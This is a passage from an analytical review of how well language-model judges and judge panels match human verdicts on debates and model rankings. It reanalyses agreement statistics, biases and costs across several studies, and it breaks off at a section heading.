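The best evidence on how closely models can match human raters comes from *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), which covers opening speeches, not whole debates. It used 631 speeches on 76 topics from the evaluation of Project Debater, IBM's system for debating people. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and various automatic systems produced the rest. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and 15 people rated each one from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its topic. Agreement between these raters was low, with a kappa of 0.24. The researchers who collected the ratings attributed this to the subjectivity of the task. They had screened out careless annotators, and the experts' speeches got higher average scores than the others.

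Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. To test whether a model could replace a person, they took pairs of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, substituted the model for each annotator in turn, calculated its kappa with the remaining one, and averaged the results. Several models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and Qwen-2.5-72B did better. Even the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B beat GPT-4o on this test.

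Because any two annotators had rated few of the same speeches, Sternlicht and colleagues also compared each model's scores with the average of all 15 human ratings across the whole dataset. They used a form of Kendall's tau suited to comparing a five-point scale with a continuous average. The table also includes two panels that combined the judges' scores.

| Judge | Rank correlation with people |
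|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, o3-mini | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, o4-mini, o3 | 0.53 |
| Panel of the 15 judges above | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.38 |
| Panel of these three weaker judges | 0.45 |

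The five smallest models, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, scored no higher than 0.1. Asking models to justify their scores before giving them helped most of the larger models slightly but made some of the smaller ones worse, partly because the smaller models' replies became harder for a program to read.

Qwen-2.5-7B scores far below GPT-4o on this measure. The two tests give different results because kappa depends on how a judge uses the scale, while the rank correlation depends only on how it orders the speeches.

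### The same ranking with different scores

Suppose people and a judge model rate four speeches like this:

| Speech | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

The model and people rank the speakers identically, so Kendall's tau is 1, and the model would pick the same winner as people in a debate between any two of these speakers. But they never give a speaker the same score, and chance alone would produce agreement 19% of the time, so ordinary kappa is −0.23. Weighted kappa, which reduces credit in proportion to the difference between the scores, is 0.33.

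Agreement on the winner is enough to decide a debate, and agreement on the ranking is enough to order the competitors in a tournament. Agreement on the score matters when the score itself has consequences, such as when a school requires a 3 to pass. The model in this example would fail speech C, which people would pass.

The strong judges in *Debatable Intelligence* were also harsher than people, but how much harsher depended on who produced the speech. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. The model's averages for the two groups were therefore about 2.5 points apart, compared with around half a point for people. Other strong judges showed a similar pattern.

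Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive, or that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out the extremes. Smoothing can't explain the difference in group averages, because if individual raters had given the GPT-2 speeches 1.5 on average, averaging their scores speech by speech would still have given 1.5.

Adding more strong judges would not correct this harshness, because they are harsh too. Using margins instead of scores would still exaggerate the gap between the two sides. A panel that has to report scores on a human scale needs to be calibrated on some speeches that people have rated.

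### What a larger panel added

Combining the scores of the three weaker judges gave a result 0.05 higher than that of the best of the three. Combining the 15 strong judges gave no improvement over GPT-4.1, which Sternlicht and colleagues describe as no effect. However, the average strong judge scored about 0.6, so using all 15 was about 0.06 better than picking one at random, a modest gain for running that many models.

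The panel may have had little room to improve on GPT-4.1. With a kappa of 0.24 between raters, even the average of 15 ratings is noisy. If we treat kappa as a correlation and the scores as normally distributed, one person's ratings have a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the average of 15 others. By the same rough calculation, a judge that knew people's average opinion exactly would reach 0.7 to 0.8, so GPT-4.1 was already close to the limit. The measure may also understate the panel's gain. It adjusts more for ties on a five-point scale than on a finer one, so if the panel's score was an average with many possible values, the adjustment raised its result less than those of the single judges.

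The high correlation doesn't show that these judges could decide a close debate. Part of it comes from distinguishing a human expert's speeches from GPT-2's, and none of the speeches responded to an opponent.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. Five strong judges from four developers all rated these above the speeches by human experts, so a panel of them would have been unanimous about which group was better. However, no people rated the new speeches. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had paragraphs and clear structure. Judges from all four developers may rate that kind of writing higher than a human audience would.

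### Online votes and tournament verdicts

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced PanelBench, an early test of whether models could judge whole debates as people do. One part contains 100 written debates from the website DebateArt, where users vote on each side's arguments, sources, legibility and conduct. Liang and colleagues merged legibility and conduct into a single language category. The other part contains transcripts of 22 debates between four teams, two on each side, from the knockout rounds of major university tournaments.

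The judging method Debatrix processes a debate one speech at a time and generates notes that it uses when analyzing the next speech. It does this separately for arguments, sources and language, then combines the analyses into a verdict. It resembles a panel whose members use different scoring criteria, although every part ran on ChatGPT.

For the online debates, Liang and colleagues scored a win for the proposing side as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the opposing side as 1. They measured the typical distance from the human result as the root mean square error, multiplied by 100. The last two rows of the table were calculated from the published distribution of winners.

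| Judge | Error, online debates | Correct, tournament debates |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reading the whole debate | 50.0 | 0% |
| GPT-4, reading the whole debate | 44.8 | 34.9% |
| Debatrix, using ChatGPT | 42.2 | 51.5% |
| Calling every debate a tie, or picking a team at random | 48.2 | 43.2% |
| Always picking the Opening Opposition | – | 72.7% |

Debatrix clearly improved on plain ChatGPT, which couldn't fit most of the tournament debates into its input, but Debatrix's agreement with people was less impressive. On the arguments alone, its error was 47.5, slightly worse than the 47.2 it would have got by calling every debate a tie. This measure favors judges that call ties when unsure, because picking the wrong winner adds four times as much error as calling a tie when one side won.

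Guessing does fairly well on the tournament debates because 16 of the 22 had two winning teams and Liang and colleagues accepted either. Debatrix beat guessing by 8 points, which is less than the standard error for 22 debates. GPT-4 did worse than guessing. Over three runs, it chose the team that spoke last in 56 of 66 verdicts, although the tournament judges chose that team in only six of the 22 debates and the Opening Opposition in 16. Liang and colleagues suspect that the last speaker looked convincing to GPT-4 because nobody could reply.

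### Debates between people and models

Zhang and colleagues used both Debatrix and three human judges, which provided a human check that the GPT-4.1 speeches lacked. Their system, Agent4Debate, divides a debating team's work among four agents, which search for material, plan, write and review. The human judges voted separately for a win, a loss or a tie, and the majority decided. Debatrix ran three times on GPT-4o-mini, so it was in effect a panel of three judges using the same model.

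In debates between models, Debatrix agreed with the human judges 66% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 74% of the time. Adding debates with human debaters lowered these figures to 56% and 73%, so Debatrix must have agreed with the judges less than 56% of the time in the added debates.

In 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate, both the human judges and Debatrix rated the system higher overall, but Debatrix favoured it more. The human judges gave people an average of 1.22 points out of 3, and Debatrix gave them 0.42.

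The same bias appears in the rankings of the ten competitors: seven versions of Agent4Debate, two simpler systems, and the human debaters as a group. The human judges ranked the human debaters fourth, and Debatrix ranked them ninth. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.60. Without the human debaters it rises to 0.78, because they are in five of the nine pairs that the two rankings order differently. So Debatrix could rank models fairly well even though it disagreed with the human judges on about a third of the individual debates between models.

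Zhang and colleagues blame much of the bias on transcription. The human debaters spoke, and a program turned their speeches into text. People rarely cite sources in speech, and transcripts contain verbal tics and mistakes. Debatrix gave people its lowest marks for language. Judge models from other developers would read the same transcripts, so adding them might not help much. Cleaning up the transcripts, or having people write their speeches, would test this explanation more directly.

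Language models also called fewer draws than people did in de Wynter and Yuan's 51 debates between people and models. People called 24% of the debates draws, while GPT-4o called 2% draws, o3-mini 4%, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 none. A panel that never calls a draw can match the human result in at most 76% of these debates. Treating a split vote as a draw might help, but only if the models tend to split on the same debates that people call draws.

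de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models do not understand what they are judging. Their evidence is strongest for individual arguments, where people's kappa with one another was 0.86 and the models' average kappa with people was at most about 0.3. It is weaker for the winner, since people reached only 0.41 themselves. The researchers also point out that the models often named one side as the winner after giving the other side's arguments more points. The winner and the points matched 55% of the time for the models, but also only 73% of the time for people. A person may reasonably decide that one decisive argument outweighs several good ones.

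### Six models that agreed with one another

*DS@GT ARC at Touché* examines debates in which a system argues against a simulated user, using arguments it retrieves from a database. Eight systems each gave five responses on each of 100 topics, for a total of 4,000. Six models judged the responses: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The competition's organisers separately published official annotations.

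The criteria came from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A response should give the right amount of information (Quantity), be true and supported (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear (Manner).

Agreement was strongest within model families. Averaged over the four maxims, the two Claude models' scores correlated at 0.84 and the two GPT models' at 0.77. Judges from different developers also agreed closely, with correlations among the six judges ranging from about 0.65 to 0.91 for Quantity, Quality and Relation.

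This agreement was a poor guide to the official results. The table gives each judge's average F1 score, which combines precision (the share of responses approved by the judge that the annotators also approved) with recall (the share of responses approved by the annotators that the judge also approved). It also gives the precision for Quality alone.

| Judge | Average F1 | Precision on Quality |
|---|---|---|
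| Approving every response | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

F1 favors lenient judges when many responses deserve approval, so scoring below a rule that approves everything is only weak evidence against a judge. The models' low precision on Quality is a more serious problem. The annotators approved 24% of all responses on this maxim but only 15% to 18% of those that a judge model had approved, so a response with a model's approval was less likely to have the annotators' approval than one picked at random.

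One system explains much of this. The annotators approved every response from the organisers' baseline system on Quality, but only 2% to 31% of the responses from each of the DS@GT team's six systems, so the baseline produced about half of all the responses they approved. The judge models gave the baseline a lower average score than any of the six DS@GT systems. Those systems ran on the same six models that served as judges, so self-preference may have contributed. The researchers' own explanation is that the judges agreed about how convincing a response sounded, and a response can sound convincing without evidence behind it.

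The DS@GT team then combined the judges with a method similar to Dawid and Skene's. When the judges were the six leading models and some simple measures such as length, the method ranked the systems exactly as a plain average did. The team next added seven judges based on a small Llama model and specified in the method which judges were related. The rank correlation between the judges' estimated accuracy and their official F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for Quality and from 0.01 to 0.08 for Manner. The highest correlation, for Relation, was only 0.58.

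The small Llama judges' verdicts correlated with the leading models' at only 0.17 to 0.27. This made the small judges less redundant, but it isn't evidence that they judged well, because random verdicts would also correlate weakly with the other judges' verdicts.

A unanimous panel can miss a basic error. On the topic that the Earth is not flat, the simulated user argued that it is round. The system was supposed to disagree but offered more evidence that the Earth is round. The annotators rejected the response on all four maxims because it took the user's side, while all six models approved it on all four. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake by calling the response a counter-argument. If so, asking the judges to check which side each speaker is on would fix the problem and cost less than adding a seventh judge.

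Debates with planted flaws could show which mistakes of this kind a panel tends to miss. The developer shippy has designed *DebateFlow*, a benchmark of four-turn debates with such flaws. One side may drop an argument, use weak evidence, leave a logical gap or fail to meet its burden of proof. Human annotators choose a winner and score each side on qualities such as how well it answers its opponent. The project has published its design and software, but no results comparing models with people.

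## Debates staged to rank answers or models, checked against human preferences

Some systems stage a debate to find out which of two chatbot answers, or which of two models, is better. Their designers check the result against the preferences of people who judged the answers or models without reading the debate.

Matching people's preferences between answers is a different test from matching the verdicts of people who read the debate. Suppose people prefer answer X to answer Y, but the advocate for Y argues better. A jury that agreed with the debate's human readers would pick Y, which this test counts as wrong. The jury can also pick X without any help from the debate, because it usually sees both answers. High agreement with people's preferences is therefore evidence for the debate, or for the jury, only if the same model does worse without it.

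Human preferences are a less direct check when debates rank models than when they rank answers. The human ranking usually comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on different questions and answers from those in the debates, so only the order of the models can be compared.

### A courtroom with one model in every role

D3, a courtroom-style system built by Harrasse and colleagues, compares two answers to a question. In its quicker version, three advocates for each answer write defences at the same time, and a model merges each side's three into one. In the longer version, each answer has one advocate, and the two argue for up to five rounds. A presiding judge scores each side from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and how well it deals with the opponent's points. In the longer version, the judge also gives the advocates feedback for the next round. One of the prompts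 includes an instruction to give feedback that will drive the scores further apart, so the judge may help create a gap between the scores of two equally good answers.

The longer debate stops early if the gap between the two scores has settled or if the debate has used up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Of 1,200 debates, 58% ended by the second round. The rule saves about 40% of the tokens and seems to affect few verdicts. When Harrasse and colleagues forced debates to continue past the stopping point, only 6% of verdicts changed, and most of those had been ties. However, a judge with a fixed bias would also produce a stable gap, so a stable gap doesn't show that the verdict is right.

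The five jurors then read a transcript that omits the advocates' names but includes the question, both answers, all the arguments, and the judge's feedback and scores. Each juror scores the two answers and gives reasons. The majority decides, and the judge's running score breaks a tie. With five jurors, a tie requires at least one to score the answers equally.

D3 uses GPT-4-Turbo for its advocates, judge and juror personas, so its results are no evidence for or against mixing models. The jurors are also not quite independent, because they see the judge's scores before giving their own.

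Harrasse and colleagues offer two proofs in support of the design, and both have problems. The first is meant to show that the score gap converges on the true difference as the rounds go on. It counts a round as a success if the gap grew, and it treats the share of successes as an estimate of the gap. A debate whose gap opens at 20 points and stays there has no further successes, so the estimate falls towards zero although the gap is large. (On coding questions, the real gaps did roughly this, peaking at 20 points by the second round and then levelling off.)

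The second proof is meant to show that taking the best of several advocates separates the answers more clearly, but it assumes that the better side gains more from extra advocates, which need not be true. Suppose the better answer's advocates always score 80 points, and the worse answer's advocates score 60 or 80 with equal probability. The average gap is 10 points with one advocate each, but only 2.5 with the best of three, because at least one of the worse answer's three advocates will probably score 80.

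### Agreement with people, and its price

Harrasse and colleagues used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 conversational questions, AlignBench has 683 questions translated from Chinese on topics such as helpfulness and ethics, and AUTO-J has 3,436 pairs of answers. The table gives accuracy against the benchmark's preferences, followed by Cohen's kappa. PRD is a system in which models review one another's judgments, and PandaLM is a model trained specifically to judge.

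| System | MT-Bench | AlignBench | AUTO-J | Tokens per verdict (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4-Turbo judge | 72.5%, 0.45 | 68.0%, 0.42 | 70.3%, 0.44 | 850 |
| PandaLM | 75.5%, 0.49 | 73.0%, 0.46 | 74.1%, 0.48 | 1,100 |
| PRD | 76.8%, 0.50 | 74.3%, 0.48 | 75.8%, 0.50 | 3,100 |
| ChatEval | 78.2%, 0.52 | 75.1%, 0.49 | 76.5%, 0.51 | 2,800 |
| D3, quicker version | 85.1%, 0.58 | 82.3%, 0.55 | 83.9%, 0.57 | 3,050 |
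| D3, longer version | 86.3%, 0.60 | 83.5%, 0.57 | 85.2%, 0.59 | 4,650 |

These are large gains, but the baseline looks weak. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong single judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Differences in how ties were treated may explain part of the gap. Harrasse and colleagues describe AUTO-J as using GPT-4's judgments. If those are the labels, the last accuracy column measures how well GPT-4-Turbo agrees with GPT-4.

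Kappa rises less than the gain in accuracy would suggest. On MT-Bench, the single judge's accuracy and kappa imply a chance agreement of 50%, while those of D3's quicker version imply about 65%. With chance agreement at 50%, its accuracy of 85.1% would have given a kappa of 0.70. D3's verdicts seem to lean more towards the side that people choose more often, and kappa discounts the agreement expected from that lean.

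The quicker version costs $0.31 per verdict and the longer one $0.47, compared with $0.09 for a single judge. These figures are probably too low. If one judge uses 850 tokens to read two answers and choose between them, five jurors who read the same answers and a debate should use more than 4,250, before counting what the advocates write. The published total is only 3,050, presumably because it counts shared text once.

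### What the jury contributed

To isolate the jury, Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors and their personas on MT-Bench.

| Jurors | Accuracy | Kappa | Same verdict with the answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, no persona | 72.5% | 0.45 | 81.7% |
| One, with persona | 74.8% | 0.47 | 83.2% |
| Five, no personas | 81.3% | 0.54 | 90.1% |
| Five, with personas | 85.1% | 0.58 | 94.8% |

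They conclude that most of D3's gain comes from having several jurors. But the table's first row, for one juror, has exactly the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge in the main comparison, which chose between the answers without any debate. If the lone juror read a debate, the debate made no difference. If not, going from one juror to five also added the debate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the jury's size.

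The second explanation is more likely, because voting alone can't produce a gain this large. On average, any two of the five personas agreed on 89.5% of their votes and disagreed on 10.5%. Voting improves on the average juror most when the jury splits three to two and the majority is right. Six of the ten pairs of jurors disagree in such a split, so at most 17.5% of verdicts (10.5% ÷ 0.6) can split that way. When the majority is right, the panel scores 1 and the average juror scores 0.6, so voting can add at most 0.4 × 17.5% = 7 points. The reported gain with personas is 10.3 points. Unless the jurors agreed less on these questions than on those used to measure their agreement, at least 3 points came from something else, presumably the debate.

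The abstract also mentions an ablation of anonymity, but the paper doesn't include one. Hiding the advocates' identities can hardly have mattered, since they all ran on GPT-4-Turbo. Self-preference is a more serious concern, because GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. Harrasse and colleagues define a measure of how often the evaluator picks the answer from its own model family when people prefer the other answer, but they report no figures for it.

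D3's lead also depends on the model. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the quicker version reached 73.9% on 100 MT-Bench questions, compared with 68.3% for a single judge and 73.1% for ChatEval. The lead over ChatEval was 0.8 points, or less than one question, compared with 6.9 points with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Auto-Arena

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Arena*, ranked models instead of single answers and used a mixed panel of judges. For each pair of models, an examiner model writes 40 questions, five in each of eight categories such as maths, coding and roleplay. In the first round, one model answers, the other criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question meant to expose a weakness, and the first responds. The models swap roles in the second round and question each other in the third. In one contest, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku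 pointed out the mistake and asked about "BANANA", which Yi-34B also got wrong.

The committee consists of the five models that currently rank highest, excluding the two debaters and all models from their families. Before the first debate, models are ranked by their scores on MMLU, an exam benchmark. Each judge reads the whole debate, declares a winner or a tie, and gives reasons. The judges then read one another's verdicts and vote again, and the majority decides. Bradley-Terry ratings turn the results into a ranking. To save money, each model debates only a few opponents of similar rank.

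Excluding models from the debaters' families is a sensible precaution, but it leaves few candidates for the committee. The first tournament had nine models from eight families, so only six or seven were eligible for the five seats for each debate. Whenever GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the nine, was debating, all the judges were weaker models.

After discussion, the chance that two judges gave the same verdict rose from 53% to 64%, and the average kappa between judges rose from 0.16 to 0.27. Zhao and colleagues note that human raters on MT-Bench agree 67% of the time, and take the similar rate as a sign that discussion brings the judgments up to human quality. But a kappa of 0.27 is still low, and judges can agree more without being right more often. Some of the increase might have appeared if each judge had reconsidered alone, as happened in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*.

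The comparison with Chatbot Arena is more informative. Zhao and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. For nine models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 120

| Version | Spearman's correlation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| Full Auto-Arena | 0.917 | 10 |
| No discussion among judges | 0.883 | 14 |
| Judges see only the first answers, no contest | 0.867 | 16 |

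Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the sum by 2, so discussion improved the ranking by about two such swaps and the contest by about three. Neither effect is reliable with so few models. Treating the nine as a sample of all models gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98 around 0.917. Discussion also required the judges to read a second time, which accounts for 42% of the system's input text.

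Zhao and colleagues then added six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Auto-Arena's correlation over all 15 was 0.921, while the correlation for Arena-Hard, a benchmark with one GPT-4-Turbo judge, fell from 0.857 to 0.454. Auto-Arena clearly did better on the larger set, but it differs from Arena-Hard in its questions and contests as well as its committee, so its advantage can't all be credited to the committee. The experiments never replaced the committee with one judge, and even the version without discussion had five judges voting.

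### Rankings from a single judge

Moniri and colleagues used one judge, GPT-4, and their ranking of nine models put three of its 36 pairs in the opposite order from Chatbot Arena's. Auto-Arena's sum of 10 means that its ranking had three or four reversed pairs. The two studies ranked different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives no sign that a committee was necessary.

GPT-4 was also one of the nine competitors, and it came first. Moniri and colleagues partly checked for favouritism by having Llama-3-70b judge all of Llama-2-13b's debates. The overall winner stayed the same against seven of the eight opponents, including GPT-4, which still beat Llama-2-13b by 21 topics to none. The exception was Mixtral, which had beaten Llama-2-13b by five topics to none under GPT-4 but lost by eight to four under Llama-3-70b. A panel would be useful for matches like this, where the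 result depends on which model judges.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025) turns exam questions into debates. Its 50 questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the wrong options removed. One model defends the official answer. The other is told that this answer is wrong, and it proposes and defends an alternative. GPT-4o, which isn't told the official answer, names a winner or asks for another round. If there is still no winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer wins. Eleven models debated one another in both roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

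Cao and Zhao ranked models by the number of debates they won and by their accuracy on the same 50 questions, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The study did not include human preferences. Exam scores can reflect memorisation, so a perfect match would not have been ideal. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, its exam accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original version.

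They also had seven different judges each run a separate tournament among the same four debaters.

| Judge | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Mixtral 8×7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 233 | 192 | 114 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 191 | 126 | 68 |
| Mistral Large | 209 | 176 | 122 | 93 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 202 | 190 | 127 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the questions | 169 | 167 | 147 | 117 |
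| Llama 3.1 8B | 167 | 162 | 144 | 127 |
| Mistral 7B | 150 | 151 | 150 | 149 |

Six of the seven judges produced the same order, so a panel of those six would have added nothing to the ranking. But the judges differed in how clearly they separated the debaters. The two Llama judges put Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o mini by only two and five wins, which could easily be chance.

Mistral 7B failed as a judge because it rarely gave its verdict in the required format. When it didn't, the program awarded the debate to the defender. Every model defended equally often, so each gained about 150 wins this way. Adding this judge's results to those of the other judges would shrink the relative gaps between models but leave their order unchanged. Having models exchange roles therefore protects a ranking from this kind of judge failure, though the judge's verdicts on individual debates would still be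 useless.

### What a panel adds when one judge is enough

The clearest comparison of one judge with several uses ordinary chatbot answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems. People had voted on the same pairs on Chatbot Arena.

| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Kendall's tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
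| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 0.778 |

The majority vote did worse than the two best judges and better than the other three. The five judges' taus average 0.66, so the panel does better than a judge picked at random would on average. Like Verga and colleagues' panel, it protects against picking a bad judge. A researcher who used only GPT-6 Luna would have got a nearly useless ranking, though that model ran with its reasoning turned off, which may be why it did so badly. The panel was also not very mixed, because three of its five members are Claude models.

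Some of the judges' biases can cancel out in a vote. Compared with the human voters, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' systems, while Haiku rated Anthropic's systems lower. But all five judges rated the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, so a vote among them can't correct that. Han and Kim add that the voters aren't necessarily right.

Nearly all the random error in single verdicts averages out when a ranking rests on hundreds of debates. To reduce the error further, money is better spent on more debates than on more judges. In Auto-Arena, a contest with five judges and a discussion requires about 3.4 times as much reading as the same contest with one judge and no discussion. If the judges' errors correlate at 0.4, five judges are worth 1.9 independent ones. For about the same price, a researcher could stage more than three single-judge contests,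 each with an independent verdict.

Judging more contests would not remove a single judge's systematic bias. One alternative, which none of these studies tried, is to use one judge per contest but rotate the models, so that the same mix of models judges every pair of debaters. The ranking would then average over the judges' biases at roughly the price of a single judge.

### How easy a high rank correlation is

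A judge can score well on all these measures without being able to tell similar models apart. Suppose nine models fall into three groups of three: strong, medium and weak. A judge always ranks the groups correctly but orders the models within each group at random. It correctly orders the 27 of 36 pairs that span different groups, and has an even chance of ordering each of the other nine correctly. Its expected Kendall's tau is 27/36, or 0.75, and its expected Spearman correlation is 0.90. It would equal or beat Auto-Arena's Spearman correlation of 0.917 about 44% of the time.

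Moniri and colleagues' models varied about this widely, from Vicuna-7b to GPT-4, which beat six of its eight opponents on at least 21 of 25 topics without losing any. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same objection about search engines, that adding more systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation even if the judge can't identify the best ones. A proof in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, supports this objection. It shows that when two benchmarks are large, the expected disagreement between their rankings depends only on the models that are hardest to distinguish.

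Correlations are much lower in some larger comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked models by having a judge compare each one with a fixed opponent. Kendall's tau between these rankings and Chatbot Arena's was between 0.43 and 0.51, depending on the opponent. The spacing of the published values implies that it ranked 21 models.

Counting the pairs in the wrong order makes these results easier to compare.

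| Study | Judge | Models | Compared with | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | five models, with discussion | 9 | Chatbot Arena | 3 or 4 of 36 |
| Moniri and colleagues | GPT-4 | 9 | Chatbot Arena | 3 of 36 |
| Cao and Zhao | GPT-4o | 11 | exam accuracy | 7 of 55 |
| Han and Kim | best single judges | 9 | votes on the same answers | 2 of 36 |
| Han and Kim | majority of five | 9 | votes on the same answers | 4 of 36 |
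| *Mediocrity is the key* | one judge, fixed opponent | 21 | Chatbot Arena | 51 to 60 of 210 |

With only nine models, the order of a handful of pairs can separate an impressive result from a mediocre one. Han and Kim simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range that the simulation produced, so a ranking of nine systems can't show whether a judge is biased or merely noisy. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined more than 40 benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (first released as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*). They found that the choice of models and correlation measure can also change the conclusion, and that researchers have no standard procedure for making such choices.

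*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fairer test, which calculates Kendall's tau only over pairs of models whose human ratings are close, but not so close that the human votes can't separate them. Judges whose overall rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.90 with Chatbot Arena's did much worse on these pairs. A panel might well be worth its cost here, since judges are most likely to disagree about close rivals, but both Zhao and colleagues and Moniri and colleagues report only correlations over all their models.

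## Debate contests judged without human verdicts

Han and Kim could tell that GPT-6 Luna was a poor judge because people had voted on the same answers. Some debate contests between models have no human votes, so their organizers can only check whether the judges agree with one another.

### A benchmark that allows ties

Lech Mazur's *LLM Debate Benchmark* (2026) ranks models by having them debate one another over ten turns. Each pair debates a motion twice, switching sides for the second debate. The ratings come from judges' comparisons of the two debaters. Each panel is meant to have three judges from three model families, none related to either debater. However, the published examples show only two judges, so there is no majority when they disagree.

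In June 2026, two judges gave the same verdict on 58% of matchups when a tie counted as a verdict. When both named a clear winner, they named the same one 85% of the time. The margins they gave correlated at 0.43. This can look like a mediocre, a good and a poor result for the same judges, but all three figures can be true at once. Here is an invented set of 100 matchups that fits them:

| Verdicts of the two judges | Matchups |
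|---|---|
| Same winner | 51 |
| Both call a tie | 7 |
| One names a winner, the other calls a tie | 33 |
| Opposite winners | 9 |

The two judges agree on 58 matchups: they name the same winner in 51, and neither names a winner in the other 7. Both name a winner in 60 matchups, so they agree on the winner in 85% of those. If each judge who names a winner chose a margin of 1 or 3 points at random, and each debater got half the wins, the judges' margins would correlate at 0.44.

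The number of ties in this example is a guess, but whatever it is, at least three quarters of the judges' disagreements are between one who named a winner and one who called a tie. The judges agree on 58% of all matchups and on 85% of those where both name a winner, so both can name a winner in at most 68% of matchups. They therefore name opposite winners in at most 15% of that 68%, or about 10% of all matchups, while they disagree on 42%.

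The 85% still makes the judges look better than they are, because the debates in which both name a clear winner are mostly lopsided. Suppose the two judges' margins follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.43. If both had to pick a winner every time, they would agree in only 64% of matchups. If the same judges instead called a tie whenever their own margin was less than 0.8 standard deviations, they would agree in 86% of the matchups in which both named a winner.

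The 0.43 should not go into the formula for the effective number of judges, because it reflects real differences between debaters as well as shared errors. What the figure does show is how repeatable a panel's result is. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, predicts how closely the average margins of two separate panels of k judges would correlate:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

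With r = 0.43, this gives 0.60 for panels of two and 0.69 for panels of three. A missing third judge therefore makes the result of a single matchup noticeably less repeatable. Even panels of ten would reach only 0.88. Rankings are affected less because they average over many matchups.

### Close calls

Judges may agree on lopsided debates and disagree on close ones partly because irrelevant details, such as which side comes first, have more influence when the debaters are closely matched. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 judge models on ordinary answers and found that their bias towards a position depended on the gap in quality between the two texts.

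In a separate benchmark, Lech Mazur (2026) reduced that gap to almost nothing by having judge models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again in reverse order. When a judge named a winner both times, the median model switched to the other version in 45% of cases. Random guessing would produce a switch in 50%, so most of these judges were not far from guessing. GPT-5.4 switched in 66%, which is worse than guessing and implies a preference for one position. A judge that ignored the stories and chose the same position 78% of the time would switch that often.

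A figure as high as 45% is unlikely in debates, because the two sides say different things. But debates between models of similar strength are the most important to judge correctly for a ranking, and the layout of the transcript influences them most. If two judges both lean towards the second speaker, they will agree about close debates because of that shared bias. If they lean in opposite directions, they will disagree, and the disagreement will look like random noise.

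### The jury that Prasad and Nguyen set aside

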